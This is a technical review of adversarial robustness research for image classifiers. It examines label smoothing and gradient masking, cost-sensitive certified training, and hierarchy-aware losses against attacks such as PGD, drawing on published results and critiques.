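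The table also contains two of the usual warning signs, since FGSM beat 20-step PGD and copied images beat both. Fu and colleagues still recommend smoothing where a quick, low level of defence is enough. But the last row of their table shows that an attacker who has never seen the smoothed network can train an ordinary one, make images that fool it, and use them to reduce the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.15%.

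### Imbalanced gradients

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains how smoothing can mislead an attack. An attack that uses the margin loss is designed to raise the highest wrong logit and lower the true class's logit. The gradients of these two terms can point in opposite directions. If one is much larger, the attack follows it, even if the smaller one points to an adversarial example.

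A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose an attacker can change a picture of a cat by a number δ between −2 and 2. The dog logit is −1.5δ. The cat logit is 2 − 2δ near the original picture, but it stays at 1.5 for δ above 0.25 and at 2.5 for δ below −0.25. At δ = 0, increasing δ lowers the cat logit, while decreasing δ raises the dog logit. The cat logit changes faster, so the attack increases δ. It gets stuck near δ = 0.25, where the cat logit is still 1.875 higher than the dog logit.

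An attack that only raised the dog logit would move left all the way to δ = −2, where the dog logit is 3 and the cat logit is 2.5. An attack on the full margin would also succeed if it started to the left of δ = −0.25, which may be why varied starting points were so effective against Fu's network.

Evening out the wrong-class probabilities pushes all the wrong logits towards the same value during training. Those logits then tend to have small gradients around each image, so the attack mostly follows the gradient of the true-class logit.

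Ma and colleagues built an attack called Margin Decomposition to get around this. It follows only one of the two terms for the first 20 of its 100 steps, switching terms at each restart. It uses the whole margin for the other 80 steps. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first three defences combine attacked training images with smoothed or altered labels.

| Network | PGD | Margin Decomposition | AutoAttack |
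|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Mądry's objective | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |
| Mądry's objective with smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% | – |
| Ordinary training with smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% | – |

The three defences at the top seemed far better than plain adversarial training but were about eight points worse. The last two rows isolate the effect of smoothing with a factor of 0.5. It added about six points to adversarial training under PGD and none under the better attack.

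AutoAttack exposed these defences even though it wasn't designed specifically for imbalanced gradients. Its targeted attacks try each wrong class separately. An ensemble that included Margin Decomposition lowered the three scores by at most 0.4 points more than AutoAttack did, so Margin Decomposition is most useful for explaining why PGD failed.

The explanation may also be incomplete. Fu and colleagues consider it too sweeping. They found that changing an attack's starting point or step size helped the attack more than changing its loss. They say they don't know why smoothing has this effect.

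### The max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, even out the wrong classes by geometry. Their loss gives each class a fixed point, or centre, in the space of the network's internal features, and trains the network to put every image of that class close to it:

*L* = ½ ‖*f*(*x*) − μ_y‖²

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of features and μ_y is the centre for the true class. The centres all have the same length and lie as far apart as possible. The network predicts the class with the nearest centre.

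With ten classes and centres of length 10, the squared distance between any two centres is about 222. An image that lands exactly on its own centre is therefore equally far from the centres of all nine wrong classes. The team made a slightly different argument, expecting that packing images of a class closely together would give the network enough nearby examples to learn a robust rule.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the model trained with this loss kept 24.8% accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD, compared with 3.6% for the model trained with cross-entropy. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 92.7% and 92.9%. Placing the centres at random instead of spreading them evenly lowered robust accuracy to 18.4%, so even spacing seemed to help.

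The attack was adaptive, since it used the new loss in place of cross-entropy. But at a perturbation limit of 16/255, accuracy was 17.5% under the untargeted attack and 13.4% under a targeted one. Any successful targeted attack also counts as a successful untargeted one, so the untargeted attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this loss as one of their thirteen defences. They noticed that the true class's logit was usually near 0 and all the others near −200, which makes cross-entropy hard to attack. Dividing the logits by a constant reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. They then moved each image's features directly towards each of the nine wrong centres in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255.

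Tramèr and colleagues also state that the defence had no adaptive test, but the version of the paper by Pang and colleagues described here reports one. That test was a targeted attack using essentially the same loss as Tramèr and colleagues' attack, yet it still left 26.6% accuracy at 8/255. The main visible difference is that Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class for each image. When the wrong classes are equally far away in feature space, an attacker can't easily tell which is nearest in pixels, so the safest approach is to try them all.

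### Wider gaps and longer distances

All these losses control the outputs for a training image, but robustness depends on how much the image must change before the predicted label does. In the example with a true-class probability of 0.6, the true class's lead over the most likely wrong class is log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, when the wrong classes have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The lead is log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, when both have 0.2. Dividing the lead by the L1 norm of its gradient gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary. If the norm is 20 in the uneven case, the estimated distance is 8.8/255. If evening out the probabilities raises the norm to 35, the estimate falls to 8.0/255, even though the lead has grown by more than half.

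Adversarial training can make a classifier more robust while narrowing its gaps. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) measured both parts of the formula. They found that adversarial training reduced the true class's lead but reduced the gradients far more, so the distance grew. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the formula predicted that 54.97% of images would survive a one-step attack at 8/255, and 56.22% did.

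The team tried to produce the same effect without adversarial examples. Logit squeezing adds a penalty for large logits to the ordinary loss:

*L* + β‖*z*‖

where ‖*z*‖ is the Euclidean length of all the logits in a batch of images. They hoped that smaller logits would bring smaller gradients. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, however, both squeezing and label smoothing left 0% accuracy under PGD when used alone. Smoothing did shrink the gradients, but the leads shrank just as much.

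Results improved sharply when Shafahi and colleagues also added random noise to the training images. Squeezing with noise reached 79.13% on MNIST, compared with 93.20% for adversarial training. They reason that a penalty computed only on clean images controls the network's behaviour only on those images, which an attacker then alters. Adding noise extends that control to nearby images. The same objection applies to complement entropy and GCE, which even out the wrong-class probabilities for the original image but do not constrain them for the altered one.

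On CIFAR-10, a network trained with squeezing and noise had 52.30% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.84% for the adversarially trained network from Mądry's team. When the designers strengthened the attack, nine random restarts reduced accuracy to 49.86%, and 1,000 steps reduced it to 40.94%. That last figure is below the adversarially trained network's 45.84%, and it is only an upper limit on the network's accuracy under attack, because the attack still used cross-entropy and did not target each wrong class.

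The remaining 40.94% may include some real robustness, but part of it would be due to noise. On MNIST, noise alone gave about 12% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, and neither squeezing nor smoothing gave any accuracy without noise.

### Soft labels within adversarial training

Soft labels have worked better when the network also trains on strong adversarial examples. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that moderate label smoothing makes adversarially trained networks more robust, but too much makes them less robust.

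An experiment by Naseer and colleagues shows why the strength of the training attack matters. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step adversarial examples that began with a large random change. Without smoothing, the network had no robustness under 20 steps of PGD. Raising the smoothing factor to 0.75 lifted its accuracy to about 75%, but nearly all of that came from gradient masking. The masking effect was much smaller when they trained with ten-step attacks instead. They also warn that defences with this kind of masking generally pass the standard checks, so passing them is not enough reason to trust a smoothed network.

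The better recent evidence comes from 2026 experiments by Lee and colleagues, which used an attack much stronger than plain PGD. Smoothing every training image equally hardly helped, but smoothing harder images more, while keeping the average amount the same, gained about two points.

That comparison suggests that evenness does not explain the benefit. In both cases the labels divided the leftover probability equally among the wrong classes, and the average amount was the same. Only the amount for each image differed. Distillation also reduced robust overfitting in a test by Wei and colleagues, even though a teacher's probabilities are usually uneven. For a picture of a car, for example, a teacher usually gives truck a higher probability than frog.

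## Can training protect against the costliest mistakes?

In many applications, a few kinds of error cause most of the harm, but evening out the wrong-class probabilities treats all errors alike. For example, labelling a malicious program as harmless is worse than labelling a harmless program as malicious, and an attacker has little reason to attempt the latter. Training can focus on the most harmful errors. Researchers have proved much stronger guarantees against a few chosen kinds of error than against all of them at once, though part of the gain comes from weaker protection against other errors.

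### Putting a price on each confusion

A cost matrix states how harmful each confusion is. Here is an invented one for a driving system:

| True class | Labelled pedestrian | Labelled cyclist | Labelled shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Shadow | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) define two measures from such a matrix. Both use the convex-relaxation bounds *J*ᵢ. A positive bound proves that no permitted change can lift wrong class *i* above the true class. Cost-sensitive robust error is the share of images for which the certifier fails to rule out at least one costly target. Robust cost is the total cost of all the confusions it fails to rule out, divided by the number of images. Both measures leave out classes, such as shadow here, whose confusions all have zero cost.

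Suppose the test set has 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. The certifier can't rule out "cyclist" for 30 of the pedestrians, and for 10 of those 30 it can't rule out "shadow" either. It also can't rule out "shadow" for 5 cyclists. The cost-sensitive robust error is 35/200, or 17.5%, and the robust cost is (30 × 1 + 10 × 10 + 5 × 10)/200, or 0.9.

Neither measure requires the model to classify an image correctly. If mistaking a 4 for a 9 is the only costly error, the model still succeeds by both measures when an attacker makes it label a 4 as a 7. Robust cost is also pessimistic, because it adds up the costs of every wrong label that has not been ruled out for an image, while an attacker can give the image only one label.

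### Certified training with costs

Zhang and Evans adapted the certified training method that Wong and Kolter had published in 2018. Their loss is

average of −log *p*_y(*x*) + α · Σⱼ (1/*N*ⱼ) Σ log(1 + Σᵢ *C*ⱼᵢ exp(−*J*ᵢ))

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on clean images, which keeps the network accurate. The second runs over each seed class *j* with at least one costly confusion, then over the *N*ⱼ training images of that class, then over the costly targets *i*. A larger *J*ᵢ, the proven lead over costly class *i*, makes exp(−*J*ᵢ) smaller and so reduces the penalty. Confusions with zero cost do not contribute to this term. The weight α sets the importance of protection relative to clean accuracy.

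The higher the cost of a mistake, the bigger the proven lead needed to keep its contribution to the loss the same. Since *C* · exp(−*J*) equals exp(−(*J* − ln *C*)), a cost of 10 has the same effect on the loss as reducing the proven lead by ln 10, or 2.3 logits. Suppose mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist has a cost of 1, mistaking one for a shadow has a cost of 10, and the proven lead is 1 over both. The two targets then contribute 0.37 and 3.68 to the sum, and a small increase in the lead over "shadow" reduces the loss ten times as much as the same increase over "cyclist".

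Zhang and Evans compared this with Wong and Kolter's original method, which treats all errors alike. On MNIST, with a small network and ε = 0.2 in the L-infinity norm, the original method gave a clean error of 3.39% and left 13.80% of the test images without a certificate. The failures clustered in pairs of digits that look alike. For example, 10% of 9s lacked a certificate against being classified as 4s, compared with 0.26% of 1s against being classified as 9s.

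The table shows how cost-sensitive training changed the certified error on the protected confusions. Each row is a separate network. The CIFAR-10 perturbation budget is 2/255.

| Protected confusions | All confusions equal | Cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 → 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| 6 → 5 | 3.55% | 0.42% |
| 8 → any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| Any other digit → 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| Ten pairs of digits chosen at random | 5.01% | 2.18% |
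| The ten most vulnerable pairs | 11.14% | 7.02% |
| Any odd digit → any other digit | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| Frog → bird (CIFAR-10) | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| Dog → any other class (CIFAR-10) | 57.20% | 28.90% |
| Any vehicle → any animal (CIFAR-10) | 12.07% | 8.00% |

Gradient masking can't explain these gains, because the figures come from proofs and not from failed attacks. Clean error stayed between 2.49% and 3.52% on MNIST and was below the baseline's 31.80% in every CIFAR-10 task. Training also worked with graded costs. The robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947 when the cost of turning a digit into a larger one was the square of the difference and turning it into a smaller one had no cost.

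### Why narrow goals gain most

Training reduced harmful errors most when the cost matrix penalised only a few kinds of error. Zhang and Evans argue that ordinary robust training uses much of a network's capacity to prevent errors that don't matter. Moving the decision boundary between two classes is an easier way to protect against a single confusion.

Suppose all 4s sit at position 0 on a line, all 9s sit at position 10, and an attacker can move any digit by up to 6. With the boundary at 5, the attacker can turn either digit into the other. With the boundary at 7, every 4 is safe, but a 9 has to move only 3 to be misclassified, instead of 5. Clean accuracy is perfect in both cases. If both mistakes are serious, no boundary can prevent both, because that would take a gap of more than 12 between the digits.

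A matrix that protects only 4 → 9 lets training reduce those errors by allowing more 9 → 4 errors. The ten most vulnerable pairs probably include both directions, since each failed on about 10% of images under the baseline. This may be why certified error fell by only 37% for these pairs, compared with 56% for ten random pairs. Both matrices had the same number of protected pairs, so sparsity only partly explains how much the error falls.

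The tables don't report certified error in the reverse directions, so they don't show how much of each gain came from allowing more errors there. Zhang and Evans accepted only networks with a clean error below 4% on held-out images, which excludes the crudest trade-offs. For example, a network that never predicted "1" would never mistake another digit for a 1, but it would mislabel all 1,135 real 1s in the test set, more than 11% of the images.

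### Was the comparison fair?

The baseline differs from the new method in its loss function and tuning, as well as in the costs it assigns to errors. It has no separate cross-entropy term and no α. For the new method, Zhang and Evans tuned α for every task, trying five values from 0.01 to 100 and then seven around the best. Among the networks that met the clean-error limit, they chose the one with the lowest cost-sensitive robust error. They used the same baseline throughout, selected for its overall robust error.

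A fairer control would use the new loss with every cost set to 1 and tune α for each task in the same way. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this would matter. Clean error fell from 31.80% to 24.80% in the network that protects against "ship", and the cost matrix alone is unlikely to explain that drop. The baseline was probably giving up more clean accuracy than necessary to certify against confusions that the task ignores.

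Tuning could plausibly explain much of the smaller gains, such as the drop from 14.45% to 9.97% for odd digits. It is a poor explanation for a tenfold drop on 4 → 9 in a network whose clean error also fell slightly, from 3.39% to 3.00%.

### Costs without robust training

If controlling errors were enough to make a classifier robust, cost-weighted training on clean images alone should give some protection. Zhang and Evans tested this in an appendix. They trained four MNIST networks with the squared-difference costs for larger digits and a cost of 0.1 for smaller ones:

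| Training | Clean error | Average cost of clean mistakes | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 0.054 | 85.197 |
| Cost-weighted, clean images only | 2.57% | 0.016 | 85.197 |
| Certified, all confusions equal | 3.49% | 0.252 | 1.982 |
| Certified and cost-weighted | 3.38% | 0.060 | 0.915 |

Cost-weighting cut the average cost of mistakes on clean images by 70%, even though the network made more mistakes. It left the robust cost unchanged to three decimal places.

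That number, 85.197, is exactly the total cost of every possible confusion for every image in the MNIST test set, so the certifier failed to rule out a single confusion on either network. Cost-weighting therefore gave no provable protection. This doesn't show that an attacker could cause all those confusions, or that the two networks were equally easy to attack, because convex-relaxation bounds are very loose on networks that were not trained for them. An attack such as targeted PGD could have revealed a difference between the networks. Still, ordinary MNIST networks lose most of their accuracy under attacks of about this size, and the cost-weighted loss doesn't control how a network behaves away from the clean images.

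Cost-aware training doesn't reliably help on clean images either. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gave each image its own cost and tried several ways of using the costs in training. None consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy on real datasets, and the only clear improvement was on a synthetic one.

### Attacking a cost-sensitive classifier

Costs can also enter after training, when the classifier chooses its answer. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, studied a rule that picks the class with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable class. The expected cost of answering *A* is

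Σ (cost of answering *A* when the truth is *B*) × *p*_B, summed over all classes *B*

With two classes, the rule changes the decision threshold. If the penalty is 200 for missing a dangerous object and 5 for a false alarm, the classifier should answer "safe" only when the probability of danger is below 5/205, or about 2.4%. An attacker who wants to hide a dangerous object must then lower that probability to 2.4% instead of 50%, which means raising the logit for "safe" at least ln 40, or about 3.7, above the logit for "danger". The same threshold makes false alarms easier to cause, because the classifier can answer "danger" even when the logit for "danger" is up to 3.7 lower.

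The RAND team applied the rule to an adversarially trained ImageNet network. They chose 100 of the 1,000 classes at random as sensitive. Labelling a sensitive class as an insensitive one was assigned a cost of 200, the reverse a cost of 5, and mistakes within the two groups costs of 2 and 1. They ran three attacks, each with ten steps of PGD at 16/255. Two were targeted, one at random classes and one at classes chosen to make the mistake high-cost. The third, which they call the maxi-min attack, raises the lowest expected cost among all possible answers, so that no answer appears to be low-risk.

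| Attack | Accuracy, most probable class | Average cost | Accuracy, lowest expected cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Random target | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Costly target | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Maxi-min | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

The rule cut the average cost under every attack, and by three quarters under maxi-min, by making the classifier err on the side of caution. It also made the classifier wrong more often under a random-target attack, where accuracy fell from 57.0% to 41.4%.

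As a baseline, a classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same sensitive label would have an average cost of about 4.7, because it raises a false alarm on 90% of images and never misses a sensitive one. Choosing the network's most probable class does worse than this even without an attack, with an average cost of 6.47. The cautious rule has an average cost of 2.38 on clean images, so it does use information from the image, but a good attack removes most of its advantage. When the attacker first rescaled the network's logits to make its probabilities more accurate, the maxi-min attack raised the cost to 4.16. Hartnett and colleagues found that when the defender also rescaled the logits, the cost under attack fell to 3.39, but clean accuracy dropped from 61.2% to 57.5%.

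These costs are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve. After ten steps, attacks aimed at a costly class did about as well as attacks aimed at a random one, although they should do better. With 100 to 200 steps, many of the attacks became significantly stronger, and aiming at a costly class worked better in every comparison. The underlying network had also trained on targeted attacks, which may be why maxi-min, an attack not used in its training, did so well.

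### Certificates for one class

Shifting a classifier's threshold can give one class any amount of protection, but it lowers accuracy on the other. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* about problems such as spam filtering, where attackers disguise spam as ordinary mail but never the reverse. As the threshold shifts towards "spam", the filter approaches one that labels everything spam, which has an infinite certified radius for spam and zero accuracy on ordinary mail. They therefore compare methods only at thresholds where both classes have the same clean accuracy.

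Protecting only one class also allows a simpler proof. Suppose the classifier answers "spam" when a score *g* is positive, and *g* is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the slope at one point limits how quickly the score can fall anywhere. The ratio of score to gradient, which for an ordinary network only estimates the distance to the boundary, becomes a proven minimum:

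*r* = *g*(*x*) / ‖∇*g*(*x*)‖_q

For *g*(*x*) = *x*² − 1, the score at *x* = 3 is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 8/6, or about 1.33, while the real boundary is 2 away. The proof holds only for the class where *g* is positive. At *x* = 0.5, in the other class, the same ratio of score to slope would give a radius of 0.75, but the boundary is only 0.5 away.

Convexity limits what a classifier can represent, so Pfrommer and colleagues first pass the image through a simple fixed function. They then divide the radius by that function's Lipschitz constant. They proved that a convex classifier can still separate every cat from every dog in the CIFAR-10 training set, and they reported radii competitive with the best existing methods on four two-class tasks. Computing their certificate takes one forward and one backward pass, while smoothing requires classifying thousands of noisy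 copies of the image.

### Randomised smoothing with costs

Zhang and Evans's method needs convex-relaxation bounds, which restrict it to small networks. Xin and colleagues, who include Zhang, built a version on randomised smoothing in 2025. The standard certificate compares the votes for the top class with the votes for the runner-up. Theirs compares the top class with the most popular *costly* class, C:

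*R*_cost = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_C)]

The earlier smoothing example used σ = 0.5, with probabilities of 0.60 for the correct class and 0.30 for the runner-up, and gave a standard radius of about 0.19. If the runner-up is harmless and the only costly class has a probability of 0.05, the cost-sensitive radius is 0.25 × (0.253 + 1.645), or about 0.47. A perturbation between those two sizes may change the prediction to the harmless runner-up, but not to the costly class. If the runner-up is costly, the two exact radii are equal.

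The network has not changed in this example. The certificate is larger because its guarantee is weaker, so any improvement that Xin and colleagues report may come partly from the weaker guarantee and partly from their training method, Margin-CS.

Margin-CS adds two terms to cross-entropy, one to enlarge the standard radius and one to enlarge the cost-sensitive radius of images from protected classes. Each term acts only on images whose current radius falls within a chosen range. The range for protected images is wider and includes some that the network misclassifies, so training concentrates on correcting those. When only some wrong classes are harmful, the standard-radius term covers protected images too, because otherwise training could satisfy the cost-sensitive term by misclassifying them as harmless classes.

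The simpler alternatives use an existing smoothing method but give protected images more weight in its loss. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 cats with a certificate at an L2 distance of 0.5.

| Training | Cat → any wrong class | Cat → dog only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on noisy images | 22.3% | 50.4% |
| The same, with more weight on cats | 50.6% | 72.3% |
| Best reweighted method | 53.5% | 80.4% |
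| Margin-CS | 54.8% | 92.4% |

The gain in the first row has two sources. The same kind of training without costs certified 22.3% of cats against every wrong class and 50.4% against dog alone, so narrowing the guarantee adds about 28 points. Training with costs added another 42, bringing the figure to 92.4%. In the other column, every wrong class is costly, so the guarantee is no narrower than usual and the whole gain comes from training with costs.

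Margin-CS beats reweighting by 12 points when only one confusion matters, but by hardly anything when mistaking a cat for any other class matters. The second comparison is also sensitive to tuning. An earlier version of the paper reported 62.8% where the table has 54.8%. In a tuning experiment, raising the weights on the two radius terms from 1 to 6 increased certified cost-sensitive robustness from 22% to 81% but reduced overall accuracy from 69% to 58%. A robustness figure therefore means little unless overall accuracy is reported with it.

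Margin-CS improves on Zhang and Evans's older certified method mostly in overall accuracy, which was 80.9% compared with 61.2%. At a distance of 0.25, Margin-CS certified 93.5% of cats against being classified as dogs, and the older method certified 92.4%. Margin-CS also runs on full ImageNet, where it certified 84% of street signs, compared with 78% for the best reweighted method. It came second on traffic lights, certifying 76% compared with 78% for the top method. In both cases, its overall accuracy was about five percentage points below that of ordinary noise training.

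### Skin lesions

For the most realistic test, Xin and colleagues sorted the 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in HAM10k into benign and malignant. They weighted the error of calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse.

| Training | Accuracy | Malignant lesions found | Malignant lesions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on noisy images | 82.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
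| Best reweighted method | 81.8% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| Margin-CS | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% |

With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the cost-sensitive radius is the same as the standard one and the improvement must come from training. The improvement is large, but the starting point was poor, and Margin-CS still misses 58.7% of malignant lesions when nobody is attacking. The accuracy column is not reassuring, because the other figures imply that about 17% of the lesions are malignant, and a classifier that called every lesion benign would also be right about 83% of the time.

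### What happens to the unprotected classes

Cats gain partly at the expense of dogs. In an appendix, Xin and colleagues compare Margin-CS, trained to protect cats against every confusion, with MACER, the method it extends, which ignores costs. These are error rates on clean CIFAR-10 images:

| Mistake | MACER | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled as anything else | 40.1% | 11.1% |
| Dog labelled as cat | 13.6% | 44.3% |
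| Dog labelled as anything else | 17.4% | 9.2% |

The network now classifies nearly half of all dogs as cats. Its total error on dogs rose from 31.0% to 53.5%, and its error on dogs under attack rose as well. This is the same effect as moving the boundary from 5 to 7 in the example of the 4s and 9s. A cat is harder to turn into a dog largely because the network already classifies so many dogs as cats.

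Xin and colleagues check overall accuracy, which doesn't reveal that the network traded accuracy on dogs for accuracy on cats. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of each class, so the network classified 290 more cats correctly and 225 fewer dogs, a net gain of 65 images across the two classes. Comparing the methods at equal clean accuracy for cats and dogs, as Pfrommer and colleagues do with their two classes, would show how much of the protection remains when the network isn't biased towards either class.

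Xin and colleagues consider the extra errors on dogs acceptable because the cost matrix in this test assigns them no cost. That is reasonable if the matrix is right. But the errors moved to the class that most resembles the protected one, which is where whoever writes the matrix has the most reason to check that errors assigned zero cost are really harmless. Xin and colleagues suggest more balanced training as future work.

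## Can training make induced mistakes milder?

A cost matrix for 1,000 classes has 999,000 entries off the diagonal, too many to fill in by hand, but a tree of categories can supply them. Mistaking one class for another counts as mild if the two share a close ancestor, as two breeds of terrier do, and severe if they meet only at the top of the tree. Training with such a tree can make ordinary mistakes a little milder. Under attack, adversarial training has provided most of the protection against severe mistakes, and little further benefit from the tree is well established.

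### Measuring severity

*Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) measures a mistake's severity by the height of the lowest category that contains both the true and the predicted class. In a tree where cat and dog are animals, car and truck are vehicles, and the two groups meet at the top, labelling a cat "dog" has a severity of 1 and labelling it "truck" a severity of 2. Well-known ImageNet networks had become far more accurate over the years, but by this measure their mix of mild and severe mistakes had hardly changed.

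Averaging severity over the mistakes alone can be misleading. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 images wrong, five with severity 1 and five with severity 2, for an average of 1.5. A second classifier makes the same ten mistakes and also labels ten more cats "dog", a mistake of severity 1. Its average is lower, at 25/20 or 1.25, even though it makes twice as many mistakes and avoids none of the severe ones.

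Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues show in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) that the average severity of mistakes falls whenever the extra mistakes are milder on average than the existing ones. They recommend averaging severity over all images and counting correct answers as zero. This score equals the error rate multiplied by the average severity of the mistakes. The two classifiers then score 0.15 and 0.25, so the first is better.

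### Losses that use the tree

Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two losses. Hierarchical cross-entropy splits a class's probability into steps down the tree. For a cat, *p*(cat) = *p*(animal) × *p*(cat | animal), and the loss is

−λ₁ log *p*(animal) − λ₂ log *p*(cat | animal)

The weights are λ = exp(−α × depth), so mistakes near the top of the tree add more to the loss. If both weights were 1, this would be ordinary cross-entropy. In the earlier example, two networks had equal cross-entropy on a cat picture, but the most likely wrong class was dog for the first (probability 0.20) and truck for the second (0.29). With α = 0.5, their hierarchical cross-entropies are 0.156 and 0.213, so training now favours the first network.

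The other loss uses soft labels. Each class gets a target proportional to exp(−β*d*), where *d* is its severity as a wrong answer, divided by the height of the tree. With β = 4 in the small tree, the targets for a cat image are about 0.853 for cat, 0.115 for dog and 0.016 each for car and truck.

Strong versions of both losses mainly added mild mistakes. On a 608-class subset of ImageNet, hierarchical cross-entropy with α = 0.5 lowered the average severity of mistakes from 6.97 to 6.58 but raised the error rate from 31.58% to 37.24%. Averaged over all images, including those classified correctly, severity rose from 2.20 to 2.45. Weaker settings did better. On iNaturalist-19, a set of photographs of 1,010 species, α = 0.1 lowered the average severity of mistakes from 2.43 to 2.33 with no loss of accuracy.

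Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2023), in *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification*, compared these losses with later methods on iNaturalist-19:

| Method | Error rate | Average severity of mistakes | Average severity over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 36.44% | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.6 | 45.45% | 2.24 | 1.02 |
| Soft labels, β = 4 | 74.70% | 1.82 | 1.36 |
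| Hierarchy-aware features | 36.40% | 2.28 | 0.83 |
| Hierarchical ensemble | 35.33% | 2.15 | 0.76 |

Training with soft labels produces the mildest mistakes but by far the worst classifier. Much of this is due to the structure of the tree. An average genus in the dataset has 14 species, so the correct species has 13 siblings. With β = 4, the soft label gives each sibling more than half as much probability as the correct species, which leaves the correct species with less than an eighth of the total.

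The last two methods avoid the trade-off. Hierarchy-aware features, a 2022 method, trains a classifier for each level of the tree and penalises disagreement between these classifiers. The hierarchical ensemble, from Jain and colleagues, multiplies each species' probability by the probability a second network assigns to its genus. Using genus probabilities from the same network gave almost no improvement, so part of the gain may be the usual benefit of combining two networks.

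Soft labels can also work if they stay closer to the true class. In *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding*, Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues (2023) mixed ordinary CIFAR-100 labels with labels based on a class tree. The average severity of mistakes fell from 2.36 to 2.22, while the error rate rose only from 22.46% to 22.72%. Averaged over all images, including those classified correctly, severity fell by about 5%.

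Another option is to keep training unchanged and answer with the class that has the lowest expected severity. Karthik and colleagues proved that this is always the most probable class when that class has a probability above one half. Suppose class A has probability *p*, and the lowest category that A shares with class B has height *h*. Answering B has an expected severity of at least *hp* from the cases where A is correct. Answering A has an expected severity of at most *h*(1 − *p*) from the other classes in that category. Classes outside the category are equally far from A and B, so A has the lower expected severity when *p* is above one half. The method therefore doesn't hinder an attacker who raises a wrong class's probability above one half.

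### Attacks that cross a category boundary

In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) define a hierarchical adversarial example as one whose wrong label belongs to a different coarse class. This includes a cat misclassified as a truck, but not as a dog. They divided CIFAR-10 into six animal classes and four vehicle classes, and used the 20 standard groups of five classes in CIFAR-100.

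Untargeted attacks are a poor way to find adversarial examples that change the coarse class. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255 made every image's label wrong, but 79.73% of the labels were still in the correct coarse class, compared with about 47% if the wrong labels had been random. The team's own attack runs targeted PGD towards each class outside the correct coarse class in turn until one attempt succeeds, and it succeeded on every image.

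Adversarial training does not make the typical error much milder. On CIFAR-10, 80.00% of the errors that untargeted PGD caused in the ordinary network stayed in the correct coarse class, compared with 75.56% for the network trained with Mądry's objective and 77.14% for the one trained with TRADES. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 36.80%, 39.06% and 38.22%, respectively.

Adversarial training makes severe errors much harder to cause. The share of CIFAR-10 images that the targeted attack could not push across the boundary rose from zero to 72.00% with Mądry's objective and 79.76% with TRADES, although neither method uses the tree.

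### Separate networks for coarse and fine classes

To improve on this, Ma and colleagues built a hierarchical adversarially robust (HAR) network. One network predicts the coarse class, and a separate network for each coarse class predicts the specific class within it. Multiplying their outputs gives the final probabilities, so *p*(cat) is again *p*(animal) × *p*(cat | animal). They adversarially trained each network separately. The last two columns show the share of images that resisted the targeted attack at 8/255.

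| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy, single network | Clean accuracy, HAR | Resisted, single network | Resisted, HAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's objective | 84.31% | 79.80% | 72.00% | 79.52% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.70% | 77.78% | 79.76% | 81.23% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100, Mądry's objective | 61.96% | 57.48% | 42.20% | 52.32% |
| CIFAR-100, Mądry's objective | 58.62% | 48.53% | 24.0% | 24.4% |
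| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.12% | 46.62% | 28.8% | 28.9% |

On the full CIFAR-100, the gains are four images and one image out of the 1,000 tested, while clean accuracy falls by about ten points. The largest CIFAR-10 gain also depends on the choice of baseline, a single ResNet-34, whereas HAR consists of smaller ResNet-10s. In a separate experiment, a single ResNet-10 with ordinary adversarial training resisted the attack on 77.44% of images, only about two points behind HAR. The attack was PGD with cross-entropy and one random start per target, so a stronger attack could change the ranking.

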